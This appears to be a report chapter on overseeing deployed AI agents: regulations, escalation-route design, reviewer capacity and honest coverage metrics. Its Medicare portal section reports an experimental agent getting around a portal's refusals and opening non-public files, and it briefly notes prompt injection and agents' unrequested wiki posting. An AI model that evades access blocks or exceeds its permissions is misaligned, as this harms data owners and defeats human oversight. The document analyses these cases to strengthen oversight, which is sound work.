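Software can enforce part of the document directly. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a machine-readable specification that lists an application's agents and tools, the limits on their behavior, and the points where work must pause for a person. Separate software enforces these rules, so compliance doesn't depend on the agent itself. A prototype of selected parts shows that the approach can run, but not that it would work in a large company. Consent rules and spending limits suit this format well. People still have to check whether a reviewer such as Ana Ruiz has the time and knowledge to judge a claim.

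### What the rules require of deployers

Few legal rules apply specifically to the oversight of AI agents. The main texts cover AI in general, and a company should check which ones are binding on it before citing them to justify its controls.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Systems that people can oversee, and competent overseers | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
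| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Human oversight in proportion to the risk | Binding on agencies now |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Any organization that deploys agents | Approval at significant points, and checks on the approvers | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organization that adopts it | A managed process for AI risks and responsibilities | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |

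#### European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A vague reference to "the support team" would be hard to reconcile with that duty. A company that builds its own high-risk agent may have to meet both articles.

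The EU has postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, explains that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Both dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another extension if the technical standards are late.

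High-risk systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. This could encourage companies to deploy early. It is also unclear how large a change must be to count as significant, which may lead to disputes about agents because their deployers often add tools or replace the model.

These duties will not apply to many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, while an agent that ranks job applicants probably is. The article also argues that the Act's oversight rules fit agents poorly, because they are based on the assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that people can oversee a product designed to work largely without them.

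Some duties that affect overseers already apply. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that organizations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a weaker duty than the original one to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains but takes effect later.

#### United States

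The White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It classifies a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists the memorandum's seven minimum practices, which include ongoing monitoring, operator training, and human oversight, intervention and accountability in proportion to the risk.

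A use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a person in the process doesn't exempt an agency from these practices. Agencies had a year to document their compliance, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The two main exceptions are for small, short pilots that meet certain conditions and for waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies generally have to publish a summary of each waiver, which outsiders can check.

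The memorandum leaves agencies to decide what proportionate oversight means. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that smaller agencies may struggle to build the same safeguards as well-funded ones. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, although government suppliers may find similar terms in their contracts.

#### Singapore and international standards

Singapore's framework covers agents in more detail than the EU and US texts, but organizations don't have to follow it. Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* described the first version, from January 2026, as voluntary and nonbinding, and IMDA presents the current version as a living document that collects good practice. This may change, as the government was considering stricter measures in October, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk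 AI uses* (2026). On 4 November, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that the government was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry and other countries.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Outside auditors can certify that an organization meets it. A certificate shows that the organization has a process for making decisions about AI, but the standard doesn't prescribe which of an agent's actions need approval. A buyer who wants to know how people oversee the refund agent should ask whether the certificate's scope includes that agent, and then ask for the written definition of its oversight.

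### Whether the law should require approval

Anthropic objects to mandatory approval of every action because it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. If someone spent one minute on each of the retailer's 10,000 monthly actions, approval would take 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job, and nearly all of that time would go to harmless steps. The approver might also stop reading the requests. Gartner recommends approval for its third level but concedes that it can create a false sense of safety when approvers are rushed or tired.

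Supporters of fixed checkpoints want certain actions to wait for human approval no matter how well the agent has performed. IMDA recommends this for sensitive actions, and X0PA does it for hiring decisions. A fixed checkpoint is easy to audit, and a manager under pressure can't quietly remove it. It also protects people outside the company. Without one, an agent could reject a job applicant while the supervisor who could have stepped in was looking at something else.

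IMDA and Anthropic both consider continuous oversight of everything impractical at scale, but they differ on who should choose the actions that need consent. Anthropic's evidence comes largely from coding, so it is of little use for judging oversight of payments, medical records or dismissals, where even the first mistake may be irreversible.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires that people be able to intervene, but leaves the method open. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could extend this requirement to a few other actions that are severe and hard to reverse. They would have to define those actions precisely, since a deployer could otherwise avoid the requirement by splitting a large payment into small ones or relabeling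 a dismissal as a recommendation.

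## Defining escalation

A list of actions that need consent can't cover every case, so each agent also needs an escalation route. The written definition of that route should state the trigger, the recipient, the time limit, what the agent does meanwhile, what happens if nobody answers, who may stop the agent, and who outside the team must be told.

### The steps of an escalation route

For the retailer's refund agent, the definition and the most likely faults might look like this:

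| Step | Refund agent | Usual fault | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The evidence conflicts, the day's refunds pass 4,000 dollars, the agent reports doubt, or a customer complains | No trigger fits a case that nobody foresaw | Customers complain about cases that no employee saw |
| Recipient | Ana Ruiz by day, Tom Okafor at night | A shared inbox, or a person who can't decide | Staff forward the same case several times |
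| Time limit | One working day for a single claim, ten minutes for a suspected fraud ring | No limit, or the same limit for everything | Old cases have no decision |
| Agent meanwhile | Holds the disputed refund and works on others | The agent tries another way to finish the task | The log shows actions on the case before the decision |
| No answer | The refund stays unpaid; for a suspected ring, the payment system blocks all refunds | Silence counts as consent | Approvals carry no name and fall exactly at the time limit |
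| Stopping the agent | Anyone on duty may suspend it; only Ana Ruiz may restart it | The person who sees the problem lacks the access to act | The agent keeps acting long after someone decides to stop it |
| Notice outside the team | The bank, affected customers and the legal department | Staff wait until they understand everything | Outsiders find out first |

The recipient needs access to the systems involved and the authority to decide. The user who answers Claude Code's questions may lack these. Some problems are also too large for the person on call. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, advises organizations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks from the organization's own use of AI. At the retailer, this executive wouldn't see a disputed $40 refund but should hear about 500 incorrect refunds.

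An agent that passes a case to another agent has not escalated it, because no person has seen it. A company that counts these handoffs as escalations will overstate its coverage. AWS's *Appendix A*, a checklist of 150 practices from Amazon's cloud business, gives its highest risk rating to planning for human escalation when agents hand work to each other.

The time limit should depend on what happens while the case waits. A refund on hold inconveniences one customer, so a working day may be soon enough. A suspected fraud ring needs a limit of minutes, because the losses grow until someone acts. A shorter limit for acknowledging the case also helps, because the organization then learns within minutes if nobody has seen it.

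Holding a case can cause problems if the agent stops partway through a series of linked steps. For example, if the agent cancels an order and then asks whether to refund it, the customer has neither the goods nor the money until someone answers. The hold should therefore begin before the first linked step.

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. A needless ten-minute suspension only delays some refunds, so the retailer can let anyone on duty order one. But suspending an agent that freezes stolen cards could let thieves keep spending, so before switching it off, staff need a way to freeze cards manually.

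Whether anyone outside a company hears about an incident can depend on how staff classify it. In 2026, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company treated this as misalignment, the industry's term for unintended AI behavior. But it handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure. A Reuters report published by Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, adds that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks but discussed it publicly only after Reuters reported it. A company can reduce this risk by basing the duty to notify on what happened, such as an agent changing another company's system, regardless of how staff classify it.

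Legal deadlines may also apply. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. The Next Web attributes the deadlines to a code of practice that OpenAI signed, and notes that the wiki case doesn't fit cleanly into the code's categories of security breach and serious harm. These rules are for companies that supply the most powerful models, so the retailer would have to check its contracts and the laws on payments and personal data instead.

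### Fixed triggers and the agent's own judgment

An escalation can start in four ways:

- **A rule.** Software pauses the case when it meets a condition, such as a courier's record that contradicts the claim.
- **A monitor's alert.** Separate software notices a pattern that no single case reveals, such as 40 refunds to one address in an hour.
- **The agent's own uncertainty.** The agent judges that it lacks the information or authority to continue.
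- **A complaint.** A customer, employee or outsider reports a problem, usually after the harm has begun.

Rules are easier to audit because anyone can check whether a case met the condition and whether the software paused it. But Luo and Leon-Garcia, whose specification includes such pauses, argue that agents are useful because they can handle situations nobody listed when designing the application. A list of checkpoints written during design will probably miss some of those situations.

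EY's *Why agentic AI governance needs real-time trust layers* recommends that "high-impact or strategic calls" go to people automatically, with more human involvement in early deployments. A rule can identify a high-impact payment by its amount, but strategic decisions are much harder to identify by rule, so escalating them would depend on the judgment of a person or a model.

An agent's own judgment can catch cases that no rule covers, but it tends to fail when the agent is wrong and confident. It can also fail under prompt injection, an attack EY warns about in which text tricks a model into overriding its rules. An agent that accepts a false instruction to approve a claim has no reason to report doubt about it.

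Suppose that 20 of the retailer's 1,000 monthly claims need a person's decision. Rules catch 12 of them, and the agent raises four of the other eight, along with 50 harmless claims. The agent's judgment increases the number caught from 12 to 16, but people have to read 54 more cases. If three of the four involve the same kind of forged receipt, the retailer can write a rule for it and rely less on the agent next month.

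Severe and recognizable cases should have fixed triggers for escalation, supplemented by the agent's judgment. A trigger that exists only as an instruction to ask when unsure counts as defined but not enforced.

### How many reviewers the route needs

Every trigger adds to somebody's workload. Suppose a company has 50 agents that each escalate 40 cases a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes per case:

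50 agents × 40 cases = 2,000 cases a day

2,000 cases × 5 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

167 hours ÷ 8 hours per reviewer ≈ 21 reviewers

If the company has only five reviewers, they have 40 hours a day between them, or 72 seconds for each case. That may be long enough to read a claim but probably not to compare it with the courier's record and the customer's history. If they take the full five minutes, they decide 480 cases a day and leave 1,520. After five days, the backlog is 7,600 cases, or nearly 16 days of work. The escalation rate would be the same in either situation, because all 2,000 cases reached the queue.

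Even 21 reviewers are enough only if they work on cases for all eight hours. With six hours of casework a day, the company needs 28. If the agents also run all week and each reviewer works five days, it needs 39 on the payroll.

Cases also arrive unevenly. Twenty-one reviewers can decide 252 cases an hour. If 400 arrive in one hour, 148 are still waiting when it ends, and the last of them waits about 35 minutes. The company would miss a 15-minute deadline even though it had enough reviewers for the day's total.

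A company can reduce the work by narrowing the triggers or by grouping similar cases. The table assumes that a group of ten takes 12 minutes to review:

| Arrangement | Reviewing time per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 cases separately | 2,000 × 5 minutes | 21 |
| 1,500 cases in groups of ten, the rest separately | 150 × 12 + 500 × 5 minutes | 9 |
| Narrower triggers, with 10 cases per agent | 500 × 5 minutes | 6 |
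| Narrower triggers, with 300 of the 500 cases in groups of ten | 30 × 12 + 200 × 5 minutes | 3 |

Narrower triggers save the most time but let some bad decisions through. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 cases need a different outcome from the one the agent proposed, and the narrower triggers still catch 80 of them. Reviewers now change the outcome in 16 percent of the cases they see, up from 5 percent, but 20 wrong decisions a day take effect. If each is a 12-dollar refund, the company loses 240 dollars a day, far less than the pay of 15 reviewers. If they are changes to suppliers' bank details, the company should keep the broader triggers. It can test the estimate of 20 by checking a random sample of the cases that no longer reach a reviewer.

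Grouping still sends every case to a person but makes each mistake larger. If a courier's scanners fail for a morning, one reviewer can reasonably approve all the claims for parcels without a delivery record at once. A false claim for a parcel that did arrive could then be approved with the valid ones. The reviewer should see the total value of the group and be able to remove any case that looks different.

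AWS rates managing reviewers' mental workload as medium risk and setting up approval workflows as high risk. In this example the two depend on each other, because a workflow for 2,000 cases achieves little if reviewers have 72 seconds for each.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of the company's public products. Its task was to research spending on medicines.

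Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. It places the breach between 4 and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), which covers the parliamentary hearing of 6 October, dates the breach to 18 June, its discovery to August and the notice to 10 September.

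| Period (2026) | Delay | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach until a review of old runs | Trigger |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI gathered more facts before telling the agency | Time limit for notice outside |
| 10 to 11 September | 36 hours | An email waited in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | Recipient, and no fallback without an answer |
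| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency checked the report while the portal stayed online | Time limit, and what the system does meanwhile |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | News reached the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | Notice outside the team |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier, so the first delay could be a little shorter and the second a little longer.

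The missing trigger caused the longest delay. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal also returned blocks telling the agent "no", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent found a way around them instead of stopping to ask. A rule that paused the agent after repeated refusals might have caught this, but many refusals on the web are harmless, so the rule would also create extra cases to review.

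The portal's operator, Services Australia, hadn't noticed either. At the hearing, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted a search through earlier runs. By October, the company was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day searching for such incidents.

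Kwon said OpenAI delayed the notice because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". A brief warning in August, followed by corrections, would have served the agency better. Waiting had some justification, since a mistaken warning can cause needless alarm and misdirect investigators, but four weeks of checking didn't produce a complete account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had no evidence that the model accessed credentials, while its later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

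OpenAI's choice of recipient added another day and a half of delay. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They used an address that Services Australia checked once a day. If OpenAI's procedure had required an acknowledgment within a few hours, the lack of one would have prompted staff to contact someone else the same day.

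Services Australia began sorting through the report on Friday afternoon, started validating it on Monday and took the portal offline at 6pm on Tuesday. It could have taken the portal offline first and validated the report afterward. The portal held aggregate statistics used mainly by researchers, so a few days offline would probably have done little harm.

The agency rated the incident as low-impact, which was reasonable because there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But the rating measured damage and didn't reflect how unusual the event was. On 19 September, a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, and the agency's security chief said it hadn't. An escalation rule could require wider notice when an incident is the first of its kind, even if the damage is small.

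The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 83 of those days to send the email, so better procedures at Services Australia could have saved nine days at most. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That suggests the trigger and the notice have both improved, though it is one case and the company's own account.

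At the time, companies could decide for themselves whether to notify the government, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government's review covered several of the same steps. Its *Terms of Reference*, from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), lists reporting thresholds, responsibilities and escalation pathways. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all of the review's recommendations and said they included mandatory reporting. However, the third recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

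Australia still has no fixed deadline for reports of this kind, though the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately, and Anthropic told the hearing that it would do so "within a matter of days, or sooner". To check either promise, an auditor would need a time limit in hours and an agreed starting point.

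## Calculating coverage

Control coverage is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on choices. In the invented example below, one company could truthfully report coverage of 24, 40, 50 or 85 percent. Many companies also collect figures that resemble coverage but measure something else, so it helps to separate them out first.

### Sorting the measures in use

*Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 1* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024, NIST SP 800-55) divides security measures into four types. Implementation measures record whether a control is in place. Effectiveness measures show how well it works, and efficiency measures show how quickly. Impact measures show how security affects the organization's wider goals, including the cost of incidents. Applied to AI agents, these measures show whether a control exists, whether it works and what harm remains.

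| Measure | What it shows | NIST type | Is it a coverage measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents with a named owner | A control exists | Implementation | Yes, for ownership |
| Share of runs with a complete log | A control exists | Implementation | Yes, for logging |
| Share of agents with defined oversight and escalation | Two controls exist | Implementation | Yes |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | A control works | Effectiveness | No |
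| Time to contain a misbehaving agent | A control works fast enough | Efficiency | No |
| Escalation rate | How many cases reach a person | None on its own | No |
| Reversal rate | How often people undo an agent's work | Effectiveness, if people check a known share of the work | No |
| Cost of incidents | What harm remains | Impact | No |

Several of these measures come from proposals for managing large numbers of agents. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, suggest seven for hospitals, including the share of agents with a named owner and the number of "orphan" agents that run without active ownership or approval. Their highest maturity level requires at least 99 percent of agents to have an owner. They describe this threshold as expert-derived, so it is a considered opinion rather than evidence that 99 percent is safer than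 95.

*Governance Best Practices*, an online guide for builders of agents, defines log completeness as the percentage of runs with complete, readable logs. If a company counts its total runs from the logs themselves, the runs of an agent that sends no logs are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so the result can still be 100 percent. The company should get the total from another source, such as the model provider's bill.

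Time to contain also needs a precise definition. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), which proposes a governance design, lists it among measures that still need experimental validation. Prakash and colleagues use the median time to revoke an agent's credentials after the agent retires or its task changes, and their highest level allows 48 hours. In *How do teams measure whether AI transformation is actually under control?*, NHIMG asks for revocation within minutes. Two days may be fine for a retired agent but not for one that is paying false claims. The median can also hide slow cases. If a company revokes six agents' credentials within an hour and the other five after a month, its median is under an hour.

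Incident figures include only what somebody noticed. Until August, OpenAI's count of breaches would have left out the one involving the Medicare portal, and better monitoring would have raised the count. A rise in recorded incidents after a company extends its monitoring is therefore weak evidence that its agents have become more dangerous.

### Measures often mistaken for coverage

The escalation rate is the percentage of runs that lead to human review. A higher rate doesn't mean wider coverage. A company with escalation routes for all its agents might have a rate of 2 percent because most cases are easy, while a company with routes for a tenth of its agents might have a rate of 8 percent. There is also no good benchmark for the rate. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, vendors of customer-service agents report escalation rates from 2 to 26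 percent. The paper treats these as marketing claims because vendors define a resolved case in different ways.

A higher escalation rate isn't necessarily safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with each case and becomes more likely to approve without looking. In the model, safety is highest when the agent escalates only some of its actions. Because the reviewers are simulated, the result is better evidence for the general point than for any particular rate.

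The reversal rate, the share of all actions that people reverse, can be even more misleading because it depends on how much they check. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's actions are wrong and that reviewers reverse every wrong action they see. The reversal rate is 1 percent if they check everything but 0.05 percent if they check a random 5 percent, so the same agent appears 20 times as reliable with less oversight.

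A change in the disagreement rate over time is more informative, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether it falls as reviewers tire. But the rate could also fall because the agent has improved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking it together with the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which is the only one of these measures based on known right answers.

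The amount of checking is a poor measure of coverage. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. A company that counts completed reviews, or asks reviewers how sure they are, could therefore record plenty of oversight while defects get through.

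Some published measures use the word "coverage" for something else:

- **Work that nobody reviews.** In *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether an agent is ready to deploy, "autonomous coverage" is the share of finished work that a company accepts without human review. A figure of 80 percent means that a person sees only 20 percent.
- **Points where software can step in.** *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides an agent's cycle into seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. "Mediation coverage" is the fraction of them at which the control software can intervene. Software that can act only just before the agent does scores one in seven, or 14 percent, even though it can still block a bad payment there.
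- **Types of security tool.** *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), which deals with AI accounts that employees own, counts how many of seven families of security tools are active. A company could score 100 percent with tools that each reach only a few agents.
- **Resistance to attack.** Bhagyashree, in *How to Measure AI Agent Security Coverage*, a blog post for the security vendor Akto, lists eight metrics. Seven measure things like how often attacks succeed or how long staff take to respond. The eighth, detection coverage, is a share of attack techniques, not of agents.

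These measures can still be useful. *READY or Not*, for example, combines autonomous coverage, the share of jobs accepted without review, with the reviewers' success rate to estimate how reliable the agent and reviewers are together. Suppose a company accepts 800 of 1,000 finished jobs without review, and 780 of them are right. Reviewers get the other 200, and 180 end up right. In total, 960 jobs are right, or 96 percent. A buyer who sees only "80 percent coverage" might think that people check most of the work, when they check a fifth of it.

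### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 120 agents in production listed in its inventory, but a comparison of two sources suggests that it has about 150. For each listed agent, the company has checked whether oversight and escalation are defined, then whether the company's systems enforce both, and finally whether both have passed a test.

| Agents that have | Number | Share of 120 known agents | Share of 150 estimated agents |
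|---|---|---|---|
| Defined oversight | 90 | 75% | 60% |
| Defined escalation | 72 | 60% | 48% |
| Both defined | 60 | 50% | 40% |
| Both defined and enforced | 45 | 37.5% | 30% |
| Both defined, enforced and tested | 36 | 30% | 24% |

The company could report 50 percent by counting written definitions and leaving out the agents it hasn't found. If it includes those agents, the figure is 40 percent. If it also requires a passed test, the figure is 24 percent. The same result comes from multiplying the share at each step:

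60/150 × 45/60 × 36/45 = 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.24

An organization that reports only the last step can truthfully say that 80 percent of its enforced controls passed their tests, but that figure excludes the 105 agents that did not reach this step.

The 40 percent figure treats all 30 unlisted agents as lacking coverage. Some may have an overseer whom nobody recorded, so the true share with both definitions could be as high as 60 percent (90 of 150). It still makes sense to count them as uncovered, because the company has no evidence that they are covered. Coverage is between 35 and 46 percent if the total number of agents is between 130 and 170, the range given earlier.

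The company can also use the table to decide what to do next. Of the 60 known agents without both definitions, 30 have only oversight defined, 12 have only escalation and 18 have neither. Writing proper escalation routes for the 30 that already have an overseer would raise defined coverage of known agents from 50 to 75 percent. For the nine agents whose controls are enforced but not successfully tested, the company should repair the controls that failed and test the ones that have not been tested.

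### Weighting by action and by risk

A weighted figure takes account of how much each agent does, or how much harm it can do:

weighted coverage = total weight of the agents with the control ÷ total weight of all agents

The weight can be the number of actions each agent takes. In the illustration, the 120 known agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, and the 60 with defined oversight and escalation take 850,000 of them, so coverage by action is 85 percent. But if the company counts only irreversible actions, coverage is 30 percent, because the same 60 agents take 2,400 of the 8,000.

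| | Agents with both definitions | Other known agents | Share with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| All actions | 850,000 | 150,000 | 85% |
| Irreversible actions | 2,400 | 5,600 | 30% |

Among the agents without both definitions, 3.7 percent of actions are irreversible, compared with 0.3 percent among the others. The company has mostly covered busy agents that do little lasting harm. This could happen if it began with coding agents, whose developers were already watching, and put off covering those that send letters and payments.

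The 85 percent figure means that the agents taking those 850,000 actions had an overseer and an escalation route on paper, not that a person looked at the actions. It also leaves out the 30 unlisted agents. If each of those takes 2,500 actions a month, the average for the listed agents without both definitions, the total rises to 1,075,000 and coverage falls to 79 percent.

It is tempting to combine all this in one score by giving an irreversible action more weight than a reversible one. The result then depends on the weight:

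| Weight of one irreversible action | Combined coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 36% |

No data can establish whether an irreversible action is generally 10 or 1,000 times as important as a reversible one, so a company could choose the weight that gives the score it wants. The index in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* also depends on an assumed number. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* assumes that when employees own the accounts, a company can enforce only a quarter of what governance frameworks cover, which gives an enforceable coverage of about 23 percent. Assuming a half instead would give about 46 percent.

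Weights have a firmer basis when they estimate money lost. Schroeder and colleagues point out that judging how much a measure matters requires both the likelihood of an event and its impact. Suppose one agent pays 1,000 refunds of $12 a month, another changes five suppliers' bank details a month, and each gets 1 percent of its actions wrong. If a wrong refund loses $12 and a wrong bank account loses $200,000, the expected monthly losses are $120 and $10,000. The second agent should therefore get about 83 times the weight, though it takes far fewer actions. However, the error rate for rare actions is usually a guess, and some harms, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant, are hard to express in money.

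A company can avoid weights by setting different requirements for different levels of risk. *Control 2.12*, guidance on supervising agents under a US rule for brokerage firms, does this with three zones. Personal agents need only occasional spot checks. For agents that a team shares, the owner supervises and reviewers sample 10 percent of the work. Agents that serve the whole enterprise need a senior supervisor, real-time monitoring and human approval for high-risk actions. An agent would count as covered only if it met the requirements for its zone. The company should report each zone separately, because with 100 well-supervised personal agents and five unsupervised enterprise agents, overall coverage would still be about 95 percent.

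Whichever method it uses, the company should define risky actions by their effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* describes a support agent that could avoid the approval limit on refunds by issuing several small credits or by changing what a customer is entitled to. The paper's solution is to require approval for anything that gives away value, whichever tool the agent uses. Risky actions should be counted the same way, because if the company counts only actions from the refund tool, it leaves the credits out of its list of risky actions and its calculated coverage goes up.

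### Why separate figures cannot be combined

If the company had published only that 75 percent of its known agents have oversight and 60 percent have escalation, a reader could work out only a range for the share with both, as with EY's figures earlier. The share could range from 35 percent, if all 48 agents without an escalation route have oversight, to 60 percent, if all 72 agents with a route have oversight.

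Multiplying the two figures gives 45 percent, but that is correct only if having one control makes an agent no more or less likely to have the other. In the illustration, the true figure is 50 percent. Careful teams probably define both controls, which increases the overlap. The overlap would shrink if teams treated escalation as a replacement for oversight and defined only one of them.

The more controls there are, the wider the possible range for the share of agents that have all of them. If a company has five controls that each apply to 90 percent of its agents, the share with all five could be as low as 50 percent, because each control might be missing from a different 10 percent of agents. With ten such controls, the share could be zero, even though a dashboard could show 90 percent coverage for each control.

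A simulation by Prakash and colleagues shows how this can happen with averages. They modeled hospitals under their own governance design, using assumed failure probabilities. A hospital reached the second of four maturity levels only if it met all seven thresholds at once. After six months, the average medium-sized hospital met six thresholds and narrowly missed the seventh, with 0.12 incidents per agent per month against a limit of 0.10, but only 19.5 percent of simulated runs met all seven. The figures describe simulated hospitals rather than agents, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict what a real hospital would achieve.

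NHIMG recommends judging control by the weakest link, not the average system. For coverage, this means counting an agent only if it has every control the company requires of it. To count these agents, the company needs a single record for each agent showing all its controls. Separate percentages from teams such as security and customer service can't replace those records.

### What a coverage report must state

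Besides the scope, formula, data source and date mentioned earlier, Schroeder and colleagues suggest documenting the type of measure, the target and the evidence behind the result. Adapted to agents, with the illustration's figures and some invented details, a coverage report could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Percentage of agents in production with both a named overseer and an escalation route |
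| Counting rule | One agent for each combination of purpose, tools, permissions and owner |
| Known and estimated agents | 120 known; about 150 estimated, with a range of 130 to 170 |
| Level of proof | 60 defined, 45 enforced, 36 tested |
| Share of actions | 85% of all logged actions; 30% of irreversible ones |
| Definition of "irreversible" | Nobody at the company can undo the effect within a day |
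| Exclusions | Pilots, which a separate table covers |
| Approval limits | 200 dollars for refunds, unchanged since March |
| Date and sources | 30 September; inventory, system settings, action logs and test records |
| Who counted | Internal audit |
| Changes since the last report | Four agents retired, with proof that their credentials no longer work; no new definitions |
| Target | Both controls tested for every agent that takes irreversible actions, by June |

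If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "On 30 September, 60 of our 120 known agents had defined oversight and escalation, 36 of them had passed a test, and we estimate that another 30 agents are missing from our list." Readers can calculate 50, 40 or 24 percent from these counts, but they couldn't work out the other two figures from "50 percent" alone.

Whoever calculates coverage should not also own the data. Schroeder and colleagues recommend this separation to avoid conflicts of interest, but accept that smaller organizations may not manage it. A small firm could ask someone from another department to check ten entries at random.

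Definitions should also stay the same from one report to the next. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 2* (2024) points out that a measure is more informative when an organization tracks it consistently over time. If the company in the illustration switched from counting defined controls to counting enforced ones, its coverage would fall from 50 to 37.5 percent even though its agents had not changed. It should then recalculate last quarter's figure using the new definition, or report both figures.

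Managers also need to know what decision the figure should inform. In the illustration, a board could do little with "50 percent". It would be more useful to tell the board that agents without both controls take 5,600 irreversible actions a month, and to ask whether those agents should keep running before someone has defined their oversight and escalation.

### How a company can meet a target without better control

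Suppose the board wants 80 percent of known agents to have both definitions by the end of the year. The company starts at 60 of 120. It could reach the target in several ways that leave every agent as it was:

| What staff do | New calculation | Figure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 45 agents without both controls from the inventory, but leave them running | 60 of 75 = 80% | Share of estimated agents, still 40% |
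| Count 181 copies of one covered agent as separate agents | 240 of 300 = 80% | Share of all actions, still 85% |
| Merge the 60 agents without both controls into 15 entries | 60 of 75 = 80% | Share of irreversible actions, still 30% |
| Write "the support team handles any problems" for 36 agents | 96 of 120 = 80% | Number of agents with tested controls, still 36 |

Nobody seems to have measured how often companies do this with agents. It needn't involve deception, since a department that tidies its list before a deadline may delete agents it believes are no longer in use. Some changes are legitimate, such as removing retired agents or splitting an entry whose copies have different permissions, so an auditor needs to see the reason for each change.

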